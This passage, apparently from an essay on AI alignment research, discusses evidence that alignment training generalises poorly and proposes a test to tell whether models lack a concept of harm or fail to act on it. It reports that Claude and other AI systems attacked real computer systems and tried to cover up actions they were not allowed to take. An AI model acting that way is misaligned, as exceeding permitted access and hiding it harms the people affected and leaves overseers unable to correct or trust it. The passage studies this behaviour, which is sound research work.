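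Experience with recent models is less encouraging than the best experiments. Lindsey (2026) wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reported that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. His statement about alignment training is a general judgement, not a measurement. It is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, whose more obvious method also failed to transfer, and whose successes came from older models and a limited set of tests.

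Poor generalisation could mean that a model's concept of harm doesn't cover the new situation, or that it does but doesn't govern what the model does. The cover-ups suggest the second explanation, since a system has most reason to hide an action if it represents somebody as objecting to it. Showing a model a record of another AI taking the same action and asking whether it was wrong could help distinguish the two. A model that condemns the action in others but takes it itself has a problem with conduct, whereas one that sees nothing wrong in either case may lack the concept. The test would be less informative about a model that had only learned to predict what people condemn, because it could answer correctly without using that knowledge to guide its actions.
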